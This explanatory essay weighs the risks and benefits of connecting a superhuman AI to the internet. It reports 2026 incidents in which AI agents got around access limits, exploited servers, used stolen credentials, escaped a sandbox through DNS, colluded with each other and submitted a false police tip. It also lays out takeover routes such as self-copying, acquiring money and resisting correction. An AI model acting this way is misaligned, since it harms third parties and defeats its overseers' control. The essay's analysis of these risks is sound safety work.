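# Should a superhuman AI have access to the internet? The arguments, the evidence and the trade-off

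## What it means to give an AI access to the internet

Whether an AI more capable than humans should have access to the internet is a long-standing question in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. With access, the AI might speed up medicine and technology, because it could look things up, order materials and run experiments without waiting for people. It might also act against human interests in ways nobody could stop, up to an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. The question became practical in October 2026. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, cut live internet access across its internal evaluations that month after finding that Claude had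 bypassed safeguards on real websites. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, announced the same month that it would train its frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given time) without the internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* links this decision to an incident in July, when OpenAI's own test agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code environment.

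Neither company has a superhuman AI. The term means a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. It follows the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The systems of late 2026 seem to outdo experts in some domains, but the definition requires virtually all of them. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He also complained there that AIs remain "remarkably bad" at writing.

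Test scores are just as uneven. In TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of vendors' own figures, Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, and 51.4% on AutomationBench, where a Google model scores slightly higher. These percentages don't compare the model with a person, so they don't measure how far off Bostrom's threshold is, and nobody seems to know. In *AI #195*, Zvi thought that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but added that they might not.

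### Five levels of access

Internet access comes in degrees, and one task can illustrate the differences. Suppose a doctor asks an AI to find a treatment for a patient with a disease that only a few hundred people have.

With no connection, the AI works from what it learned in training and whatever the doctor types in or uploads. It can reason from the faulty gene to the protein it disturbs, look for existing drugs that act on that protein, and write out experiments that would tell the candidates apart. It can't learn of a trial that opened last month unless somebody gives it the document, check whether the drug it recommends is still on sale, or access a third party's computer. An AI is isolated if it has no connection to outside networks and can affect the world only through the people who read its output. That effect can still be large, because a reader may follow bad advice or carry out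 a plan without seeing what it leads to.

Whether an AI is isolated depends on what it is connected to, not on what job it does. Writers on the subject often picture the isolated AI as an oracle, an AI built only to answer questions, but it could also spend months on an engineering project inside a closed set of machines. An oracle, in turn, could have access to a live search engine.

An offline copy of the web is a stored collection of pages that the AI can search and read without contacting any real website. OpenAI already offers one as a setting to certain organisations, including some in healthcare and government. With it, the doctor's AI can search published case reports that it never saw in training. But pages that matter for a rare disease may be missing or out of date. According to OpenAI's help page *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, this can happen to pages that are new,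 rarely visited, behind a login or closed to automated collection by their owners. A small patient association's website could easily be affected, and so could a trial listing that changed this morning. OpenAI promises no refresh schedule for any particular address, and the search results may not show when it stored a page, so the doctor may be unable to tell whether a safety warning is current.

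An AI that reads stored copies of web pages sends nothing to the pages' owners, but text on those pages can still influence the AI. OpenAI warns that stored pages may contain false information or malicious instructions. For example, the seller of a useless drug could have added text to a page before it was copied, telling any AI that reads it to recommend the drug.

Reading live pages closes most of the gaps. The AI can see whether the trial still has places, or find a preprint that somebody posted last night. It is now on the live internet, the real network, where its requests reach other people's computers and can change things there. Even a plain search gives something away, since a query that combines a mutation, an age and a home town may identify the patient to the search provider. (OpenAI presents its offline search partly as a way to keep such queries from going to an outside provider.)

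Reading is also harder to separate from acting than it sounds. A web address can carry a command to a badly built server, which is one reason Anthropic limits the length of the addresses that some of its page-fetching tools accept. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that several Claude models got around the limit with free services that shorten web addresses. In a case similar to the doctor's request, Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public tool for scientific analysis when it returned an error. The model fetched files from the server, found a flaw in the code of one of them, and used it to run its own commands on the server and finish the calculation.

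The next step is to let the AI act through a browser, where it can fill in forms, use accounts and make payments. This could save the patient weeks. The AI could write to the specialists who have seen the disease before, request hospital records, apply for a place in the trial, and order and pay for a genetic test. But its actions, including its mistakes, now affect third parties. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions barred it from logging in and sharing personal information, but not from submitting forms. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic believes Claude was making up example content and did not intend to deceive anyone. The police flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it to their crime centre. A false entry in a register of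 rare-disease patients might be harder to spot, because it would look like the other entries.

With the widest access, the AI runs code on an open network connection. It could download genetic datasets, install specialised software, screen millions of molecules on rented computers and perhaps send instructions to a laboratory that takes orders online. It could also do anything a skilled intruder can. In one of the test incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, a software package from Claude was live for about an hour and ended up on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, through which Claude obtained and used the company's credentials, Fortune (2026) reported. An act like this, taken on outside systems without anyone's permission, is an unauthorised action.

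An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers and users do not want. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) treated the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as a problem of means, because the models seemed intent on completing the tests they had been set and showed no sign of independent goals. This distinction makes little difference to the owner of the server, but it matters a good deal for predicting what a more capable system would do, since an AI that breaks rules to finish a task calls for different remedies from one that is pursuing its own goals.

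All five levels describe the access a developer means to allow, which may differ from the access a model actually has. OpenAI runs some of its training and testing in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that restrict what a model's code can do and whether it can affect anything outside. For some tasks the company switched off the internet inside them but would still give models access to an internal service for installing software packages. Nor can it disconnect the sandboxes completely, because running and supervising the experiments requires outside connections, according to ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*, an Israeli news report on OpenAI's October decision. The company therefore has to stop the agents from using the connections it keeps open, which it has not always managed to do. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said that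 a model had found a way out of its offline copy of the web on September 20, through a faulty setting in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. For a while, the model had more access than OpenAI had chosen to give it.

### Training, testing and use

A developer also has to decide when to grant access, and the answer can differ between training, testing before release, and use by customers.

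During training, the developer is still shaping the model, often by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success. Nobody is waiting for the results, but the model needs realistic practice, and a stored copy of the web can supply much of it. OpenAI has said publicly that the live internet isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation", as Engadget reported. Access also carries a risk specific to this stage, because a model that gets around a restriction and is rewarded for finishing the task learns to get around restrictions. Anthropic has found that some of its own environments did this and is removing or repairing them, according to The Tribune. Access during training therefore seems to add comparatively little, and a model that misuses it may learn to do so again.

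A model can have fewer protections when it reaches the internet during a test than it will ever have in a customer's hands, because testers often want to see the worst it can do. In the evaluations behind the July incidents, Anthropic measured what its models could do in cyberattacks. It ran them without the monitoring and the classifiers (programs that detect and block misuse) that accompany them on release, although the models kept their own safety training. They reached the internet by accident, through a configuration error in an outside company's test environment. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, again with the cyber safeguards off. The model took a series of unauthorised actions, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. But if a test keeps the model offline,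 the developer has to guess how it will behave online.

Customers are often paying for the access itself. OpenAI's Dots agents browse the web and use apps on a person's behalf, and they would have little to offer without a connection. ynet notes that the October decision did not affect ordinary users' browsing, so the doctor's AI may read live trial listings even though its developer trained it entirely on stored ones. The safeguards are on by this point, but the requests are far more varied than any test, and the forms and payments are real. If a developer keeps a model offline through training and testing, the model first reaches the live internet when customers, possibly a great many of them, start using it.

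Good results at one stage don't carry over to the next. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave its own staff limited use of a model trained for very long tasks. Internal use like this is a stage between testing and release, when the model does real work but the public can't yet use it. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it.

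A rule that covers only customers may come too late. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* states that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. If that holds for a superhuman AI, the internet connection that matters most might be one it has during internal development or testing, months before there is a product to regulate.

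### Evidence about a system that nobody has observed

No experiment can settle what a superhuman AI would do with internet access, because none exists yet. Theoretical arguments start from premises about an AI's goals and abilities, and they can apply to a system of any strength, but they can't show that the system somebody eventually builds will satisfy those premises. Formal models add numbers to the same reasoning. They can be used to calculate, for instance, how small a chance of catastrophe would be enough to outweigh a given medical benefit. The inputs are still judgements, and a precise result can make them look more certain than they are.

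Researchers can test what internet access adds by giving one model the same tasks with and without it. This is about the cleanest way to find out, but the results cover only today's models and tasks that somebody thought of in advance. Zvi warned in *AI #197* that AI will gain abilities in ways people were not considering, and that anyone with a fixed list of what it will do is starting from a bad premise. The warning applies to confident hopes as well as confident fears. It is a commentator's opinion, but the events of 2026 make it hard to dismiss.

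Reported discoveries show that AI systems can contribute to science outside tests. They support giving an AI internet access only if that access helped make the discovery, and an AI may not need the internet to prove a theorem. Companies also have much more reason to announce successes than months of unsuccessful work.

One confirmed break-in proves that an AI can break into a system, but there may be more cases than we know about. Fortune reported that none of the organisations Claude broke into in the July incidents had noticed before Anthropic told them. The false homicide tip was submitted on July 18, and Anthropic didn't find it until September 28. If incidents involving current models can go unnoticed for that long, the absence of known incidents would be weak evidence that a much more capable system had caused none.

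Developers' decisions are informative because developers see test results that outsiders don't and give something up when they cut access. But they also act under commercial and political pressure, and their decisions concern their current models. OpenAI tied its restriction to the present state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, so it has not said what it would do with a superhuman AI.

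Surveys can record what risks people are willing to accept, but not how large those risks are. People's willingness is relevant when the consequences fall on those who never agreed to the connection. Their answers depend heavily on how they interpret the question. Someone who supports internet access may be picturing the doctor's AI looking up a clinical trial, while an opponent may be picturing the same AI with an open network and a credit card.

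## The argument that a connected superhuman AI could turn against humans

The main argument against connecting a superhuman AI to the internet is older than the systems that made the question practical, and it doesn't depend on how they work. Several people supplied its parts, mostly between 2007 and 2014. Together the parts make four premises:

1. The AI's goals may differ from ours. Bostrom defended this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he argued that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.
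2. Almost any goal makes it useful to keep operating and to gain resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), and Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later gave versions of their own.
3. The internet supplies the means. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an early writer on AI risk, described how an AI that starts out as mere software could come to reshape the physical world.
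4. The result may be irreversible. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for this: once an unfriendly superintelligence exists, "it would prevent us from replacing it or changing its preferences".

If all four are true of some AI, connecting it could lead to an existential catastrophe that nobody wanted. Critics have disputed all four, but some of their objections fail because they assume that the AI would have to hate humans to cause such a catastrophe.

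### Three meanings of "turn against humans"

"Turn against humans" could mean hostility, as it usually does in films. A hostile AI has harming people as one of its goals, perhaps because somebody built it that way.

An AI could also turn against humans out of indifference. People might stand in the way of some unrelated goal, and that goal might give the AI no reason to spare them. As Yudkowsky put it, the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else.

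An AI could also turn against humans through excessive zeal, by pursuing the task its users set further than they would have allowed. Axios interpreted the July 2026 incidents roughly this way. Long before, Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, imagined an extreme case in which an AI working on the Riemann Hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers.

The argument requires only that the AI be indifferent to what people care about. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that values only calculating the decimals of pi. It might have this goal even if nobody asked for the decimals. It could calculate more of them with more computers, and people might switch it off or want the computers for themselves. An AI that reasons well about its goal would notice both facts. Hostility would make matters worse, and an AI could come to ignore what people care about by pursuing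 a task too zealously, but the argument depends on neither. Even excellent evidence that a model bears nobody ill will would therefore not refute the argument.

### Whether its goals would differ from ours

Bostrom supports the first premise with what he calls the orthogonality thesis, the idea that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. A person can plan a robbery as carefully as a rescue, and Bostrom thinks this remains true at any level of skill.

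One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would see what is right and act on it. Bostrom replies that his thesis could hold even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, because an AI might be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand them fully. The economist Bryan Caplan, who answered Yudkowsky's version of the argument point by point, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

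A possible combination may still be unlikely. Developers train their models on human writing and then reward the behaviour they like, which ought to favour goals that people recognise, rather than a random pick from everything a mind could want. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* lists several "pillars" of the case for doom and calls each "mostly or entirely false". One of them is the idea that AI systems will spontaneously "grow their own goals".

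However, an AI can acquire unintended goals if training rewards something slightly different from what the developer had in mind. Omohundro gives an example in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A chess robot stores its number of wins in an internal register. If its designer writes the goal as "make this number as big as possible", the robot can stop playing and just raise the number. Developers can easily make the same mistake in modern training, and Anthropic has found that some of its own training environments rewarded models for getting around restrictions.

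No one knows how far the mistake would go in a superhuman system. Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company had no solution yet to aligning superintelligent AI and wasn't close to one. His statement supports the premise that the goals may differ, but it doesn't show that they will, or that every difference would be dangerous. For example, an AI that cares slightly too much about tidy code is also misaligned, strictly speaking.

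### Why almost any goal makes survival and resources useful

An instrumental goal is something worth having for almost any final goal. Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot, which he compares to a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The robot has no fear of death, but it can't play chess while it is off, so being switched off is very bad for its goal. More computing power would let it play better. It therefore has a reason to resist being switched off, copy itself to other machines and take resources from whoever has them.

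Bostrom calls the general pattern instrumental convergence. He lists five instrumental goals: preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. He is wary of Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an inner urge. Nobody would say people have a drive to file tax returns, for example. They file them because trouble with the authorities would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

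Information belongs with these, which matters here because it gives an isolated AI a reason to seek a connection. Bostrom cites a standard result. The value of a piece of information is the expected outcome of the best decision an agent can make with it, minus the expected outcome of the best decision it can make without it. In the idealised model this is never negative. Suppose the doctor's AI must choose between two drugs, knows that exactly one works, and gives the first a 60% chance. Its best choice without further information succeeds 60% of the time. A web page that settles the matter raises this to 100%, and a useless page leaves it at 60%. (The model leaves out the cost of looking, and it assumes that other agents can't see what this one knows.)

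The computer scientist Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics, argues that superintelligent machines would want to preserve themselves only if somebody programmed them to. Evolution gave animals that desire, he says, but engineers needn't copy it. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on such a desire, because even an AI that didn't care about its own existence would have a reason to keep running while it had something left to do. Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't fetch the coffee once it was off.

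But the coffee robot has no further use for being on once it has put the cup down, which suggests that short, modest tasks might be safe. In a footnote, Bostrom considers a similar case, an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them and check them against the specification again and again, since each check makes success slightly more certain. If checking has no downside for the AI, it never has a reason to stop, and it can always use more resources for checking. This assumes an AI that pushes the probability of success as high as possible. An AI that settles for 99%, or that tries to limit the resources it uses, would stop. Nobody knows which kind training would produce at superhuman level.

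Omohundro leaves more room for LeCun's view than his chess robot example suggests. He defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and Russell and his collaborators have worked out one way to counteract them. They leave the machine uncertain about what its user wants, so it treats an attempt to switch it off as a sign that it has misunderstood. This works as long as the machine believes that the human knows the goal best. A system that far exceeds us in nearly everything might stop believing that. LeCun and Omohundro seem to disagree more about how easily engineers can remove an incentive than about whether machines have instincts.

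The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. More resources don't always promote a goal. For example, a second billion dollars does nothing for an AI that wants to finish one game of chess. Even when something raises the chance of success, it may not be worth the trouble. Bostrom grants this second point, saying that an agent without easy ways of getting resources may do better to leave them alone.

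This argument was purely philosophical until the 2026 incidents gave it some empirical support. According to Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, OpenAI's agents worked hard to get themselves better internet connections in case these proved useful. That is close to what Omohundro predicted, though the evidence comes from one set of agents under unusual test conditions.

### What a connection adds to a conversation

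An isolated AI may be able to exploit a gullible user, but one person has limited money and time. An internet connection gives the AI at least five additional advantages.

Internet access could allow a superhuman AI to copy itself to other machines. People can switch off a program that runs in one building, but if it also runs in twenty others, they have to find all of them first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research on AI risks, lists the ability to create and maintain copies among the capabilities relevant to a loss of human control. But the AI would also need to obtain the file that contains its trained parameters, which its developer can keep out of reach, and each copy would need hardware powerful enough to run it.

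Money is easier to get. A connected AI could do paid work, trade, or defraud people, and spend the proceeds without asking its user. Banks check who their customers are, so the AI might need a person or a company to hold the account, but people lend their names to strangers for quite small sums.

The AI could also gain access to other computers through an account that somebody gives it, a rented server, or a break-in. Computers hold information, control equipment, and supply the processing power that copies of the AI need. The break-ins of 2026 showed that systems well short of superhuman can take this kind of access without being given it.

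Internet access could also let a persuasive AI mislead many people instead of a single user. It could write to a million people, tell each of them something different, and learn from the replies what works. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reports the claim that letting an AI send emails or write tweets already gives it vast power over the world. That seems too strong, because most people ignore most of their email, but an AI that writes to a million people needs only a few of them to do as it asks.

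Finally, it could hire people or laboratories to act in the physical world. Many businesses take orders online and never meet the customer. Someone who does one step of a larger job may not know what the job is, so the AI could still find enough people to carry out a plan that none of them would agree to if they knew all of it. Harmless work can be arranged the same way, which is how the doctor's AI would order its patient's genetic test.

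These powers reinforce one another. Money pays for computers and staff, and more copies can earn more money and write to more people. None of the powers is superhuman in itself, since criminals and companies have all five. People worry about combining them with an intelligence that could use them better, on a larger scale, and without fear of prison.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the inference that a highly capable AI will be a powerful one. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, describes AI as a transformative tool that people can keep under control, like electricity or the internet. They split intelligence into capability, roughly what a system can do, and power, its ability to change its surroundings. The Substack writer dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that people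 who fear superintelligence treat more capable models as more or less bound to become more powerful, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume.

Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the reason. Many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, becoming twice as good at chess wouldn't help a chess program acquire a bank. The two men also expect people to loosen those limits slowly. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not replacing it have become obvious.

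If, as this objection holds, an AI's power depends on what people allow it to do, then connecting it to the internet is one of the largest grants of power they can make. A developer who refuses is imposing the kind of outside limit that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. They might not support the refusal, because they generally favour preparing institutions to adapt over trying to prevent every harm. But someone could accept their whole theory and still think that connecting the AI is the step that needs caution.

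An AI can also gain power online without anyone's permission. An agent that finds a flaw in a server can gain access that its developer and the server's owner meant to deny it and that the law prohibits. In that case more capability does lead directly to more power, and the comparison with electricity fails. The guide also claims that risks arise when people deploy AI, rather than when they develop it. The July 2026 break-ins happened during testing, so that claim holds only if a test with a live connection counts as deployment.

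Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can far outdo people in the skills a takeover would need. They predict that it won't meaningfully beat trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, answered that there was no evolutionary pressure on the savanna to maximize either skill. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability comes from our tools, including AI, and not from our biology. That is a good answer when the person being persuaded has an AI working for them, but someone who reads an email without that help is in a weaker position.

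Narayanan and Kapoor write that controlling an AI without aligning its goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this and five of their other claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that superintelligence is a nearly meaningless idea. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong. They think this more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one.

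### Factories, laboratories and institutions

An AI could not create a factory just by sending emails. To act in the physical world, it would have to wait for deliveries and work through failed experiments, and its computers would need electricity, cooling and spare parts that people supply. Governments, courts and companies would also have to cooperate or fail to notice. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) make fun of writers who treat a very advanced AI as an alkahest, the alchemists' universal solvent, that will dissolve human institutions on contact.

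Yudkowsky answers that this dependence would be temporary. The AI would need people only until it obtained what he calls rapid infrastructure, a way to build things at its own speed. After that, events would move at the AI's pace. His main example is molecular nanotechnology, machines that assemble objects molecule by molecule. Nobody has built anything close to what he describes, and a fast takeover is much harder to believe without it or some substitute.

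AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* distinguishes two ways superhuman AI might take control. It could destroy humanity rapidly, through extraordinary technology or scheming, or it could gradually accumulate power and resources because it acquires them more easily than people do. Factories and institutions offer much less protection in the gradual case, since their managers hand over the decisions themselves through a series of individually sensible contracts. People would have more time to notice, but less reason to object at any particular step.

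An AI's dependence on people also makes its good behaviour harder to interpret. An AI that needs people to keep its power on has a reason to treat them well even if it doesn't care about them. Bostrom warns that such an AI could change its behaviour at once if it no longer gained by cooperating. If it had needed human help throughout, years of helpful work online would therefore be weaker evidence about its goals than they seem.

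### Other AIs and defenders on the same network

A superhuman AI would probably encounter other AI systems online. Security teams would be using theirs to look for it, and rival developers might have models nearly as capable. Bostrom limits his strongest conclusions about acquiring resources to what he calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals. He writes that for an AI that may face others of similar power, the reasons for acquiring resources are complicated "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". Such an AI might do better to trade or to avoid attention.

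How much protection this gives depends on three things. First, the defending systems must be nearly as capable as the attacker, and they may not be if the attacker's developer has a long lead. Second, they must work for us, but companies train their models in similar ways, so the models could share the same faults. (In July, OpenAI's agents cooperated with each other against outside targets without being told to.) Third, defence must not be much harder than attack. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reports that those who fear extinction often assume technology favours the attacker, which may be true of only some technologies. Defenders can repair their software before an attack, but an attacker needs to find only one flaw they missed.

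*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a simple notation for this race. It subtracts the combined ability of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and stop AI systems from what those systems can do:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The gap G grows whenever capability rises faster than control. Suppose, with made-up scores, that capability goes from 10 to 30 while control goes from 50 to 60. G rises from −40 to −30, which is a bad trend, but control is still twice as high as capability. The paper therefore warns that a widening gap doesn't by itself show that control is inadequate or that catastrophe will follow. It also points out that control can fail before AI surpasses people at everything, if developers connect a more limited system widely enough. Nobody can yet measure the two quantities on a common scale, so developers can't use the formula to determine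 whether the defenders are ahead.

### Whether people could take back control

The claim that a mistake with a connected superhuman AI would be irreversible rests on the earlier premises. People fix most technical mistakes after they notice them, and many harmful programs have spread across the internet without ending civilisation. But an AI is more likely to achieve its present goals if it keeps them, so it has a reason to stop anybody from changing them, and with enough of the powers above, it might be able to. Omohundro expects a capable system to "treat any barriers as problems to solve", and if he is right, it would treat attempts to correct it the same way.

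Each part of this argument can fail. Bostrom lists circumstances in which an agent has reason to change its own goals, for instance when others can inspect those goals and will deal with it only if they change. An AI with no copies elsewhere remains easy to switch off, even if it has reasons to object. One that has spread to machines people can't do without is harder to stop. People could in theory shut down the networks it uses, but hospitals and payment systems use the same networks, so a government would have to be very sure of the danger before ordering a shutdown.

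People could also lose control without any AI opposing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it passive loss of control when society relies so heavily on AI for its decisions that human oversight is no longer meaningful. This might also be hard to reverse, but it doesn't require an AI with misaligned goals, and isolating one model would do little to prevent it.

### Why no probability follows

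The argument explains how a catastrophe could happen. None of the objections shows that it is impossible, but several, above all the dependence on factories and the presence of rivals, give reasons to think it less likely or slower. Estimating its probability would require multiplying four probabilities that the argument doesn't provide: that the AI's goals differ dangerously from ours, that such an AI seeks power, that it succeeds online, and that people then fail to undo the result.

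A developer deciding whether to connect the AI to the internet also needs to estimate how much risk the connection would add. Some of the danger would remain if the AI were offline, because it could still mislead the people who read its answers, so only the added risk counts against connecting it.

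## The argument for connecting it, and whether an isolated AI could do the same good

Benefits, like risks, should count only if they depend on the connection. An isolated superhuman AI could do a good deal for medicine, so those benefits are not a reason to connect it. People who write about the benefits rarely make this distinction, because most of them imagine an AI that is online from the start.

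*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the fullest case for the benefits. It describes what "powerful AI" might achieve in its first five to ten years. Amodei defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, with every interface that a person working remotely has, including internet access (quoted in EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*, 2024). It can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions. He kept this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which discusses the dangers. His forecast is therefore about a connected AI, and he doesn't estimate what an isolated one could do.

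The "powerful AI" Amodei describes may also be less capable than a superhuman AI. In a LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader objects that Amodei gives no reason why progress would stop at the level of the best humans. In a footnote, Amodei says he thinks AI will keep getting smarter quickly, but that other things will limit what the extra intelligence achieves.

### A century of biology in a decade

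Amodei predicts that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

He has three reasons. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come much earlier. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. And several came from small projects that nobody had thought promising, so money doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could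 pursue them at once.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks because it relies on hindsight. In 1990, CRISPR was one of thousands of curiosities, and most of the others never became useful. An AI would have had to pick it out without knowing that it would. Amodei calls his numbers guesses, but even a quarter of his rate would produce about 25 years of progress in a decade.

He also sees limits to how much AI can speed up progress. Cells take time to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies in people take years. Biological data are noisy, and regulators add delays. For these reasons he is "very skeptical" that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year.

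Clinical trials worry him less. He thinks they are slow mostly because researchers have to measure the effects of drugs that barely work, and he points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. But his argument assumes that the AI's drugs would work much better than ours. Even if they did, a drug could have a side effect that appears only after five years, and doctors would still have to wait that long to see it.

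*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects human imperfections, institutions and laws to slow progress more than he thinks.

### Which parts of the benefit need the live internet

The kind of research programme Amodei describes involves reading, computing, running experiments and coordinating people, and some of these need an internet connection much more than others.

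An AI can do most of its reading offline. Amodei expects many discoveries from an AI that is better at connecting what biologists already know. The idea of using CRISPR to edit genes is that sort of connection, and an AI with a stored copy of the literature could in principle have made it. Biological knowledge ages slowly, so a copy that is three months old would hold most projects back only a little, though it would be nearly useless in the first weeks of an epidemic. Live browsing would still miss most hospital records and results of failed experiments, because they are mostly not on the public web and somebody has to ask for them.

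An isolated AI can use as many computers as its developer chooses to put inside a closed building. Amodei himself summarizes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A connected AI could rent more computers elsewhere, but a developer could also buy more for an isolated one.

Experiments require some link to a laboratory. Amodei says the AI could control laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run, as a professor tells graduate students. An isolated AI can do the second, because people only need to read its instructions.

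How much human review slows the work depends on how long each experiment takes. If an experiment lasts *e* days and people need *r* days to review and pass on each request, then each round takes (*e* + *r*)/*e* times as long as it would with a direct link. A one-day review would make a round about 1% longer for a 90-day mouse study, a third longer for a three-day cell culture, and 25 times as long for an automated chemical test that takes an hour. Isolation therefore adds the smallest proportional delay where experiments are slowest, and in medicine the slow experiments cause most of the delay.

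The number of reviews is a bigger problem than the delay. If the AI proposes 1,000 experiments a day and each review takes half an hour, the developer needs more than 60 full-time reviewers. A large drug company could pay them. But review only protects people if the reviewers understand what they approve, and half an hour may not be enough to understand an experiment that no human would have thought of.

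An internet connection would help the AI most with coordinating people. A new treatment requires hospitals to enrol patients, factories to change their production, and regulators to ask questions and get answers. An isolated AI could draft every letter for its staff to send, but it would get the replies late and second-hand. A connected AI could hold thousands of these conversations itself, though the same access would also let it mislead thousands of people.

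### Whether thinking alone can cure disease

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, doubts that a superhuman AI would achieve much by intelligence alone. In *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, he quotes a scenario then circulating among believers in rapid progress. An AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how proteins fold, and emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make custom peptides. Two days later it has the parts for a tiny machine that can build better machines. Kelly says "not much" would really happen on the day after such an AI appeared.

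He calls the mistake thinkism, the belief that intelligence alone can solve a problem. He argues that nobody could find out how cells age by reading and thinking about every paper ever written, because the papers don't contain the answer. Somebody has to do experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Simulations would be faster, but researchers would have to check them against real cells, which takes just as long.

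Protein research has since gone further without new experiments than Kelly's argument might suggest. AlphaFold, an AI system whose creators won a Nobel Prize in 2024, can predict the shape of a protein that nobody has examined in a laboratory. It learned to do this from structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. Thinking can evidently achieve a lot when the measurements already exist. It may achieve less on ageing, because many of the measurements needed to explain ageing don't exist yet.

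The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu have put the idea into an economic model. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide production into physical work *P* and intelligence *I*. A simple version of their kind of formula for total output *Y* is:

Y = (½P^ρ + ½I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is −1, the formula becomes Y = 2PI/(P + I). One unit of each input then gives an output of 1. With physical work held at one unit, ten units of intelligence give about 1.8 and a thousand give 1.998, but output never reaches 2. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. If ρ is between 0 and 1, intelligence can replace physical work and output has no ceiling. They think the two inputs mostly complement each other, and their baseline uses an estimate of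 how easily machines replace workers in manufacturing. Nobody has measured ρ for a superhuman AI in a laboratory.

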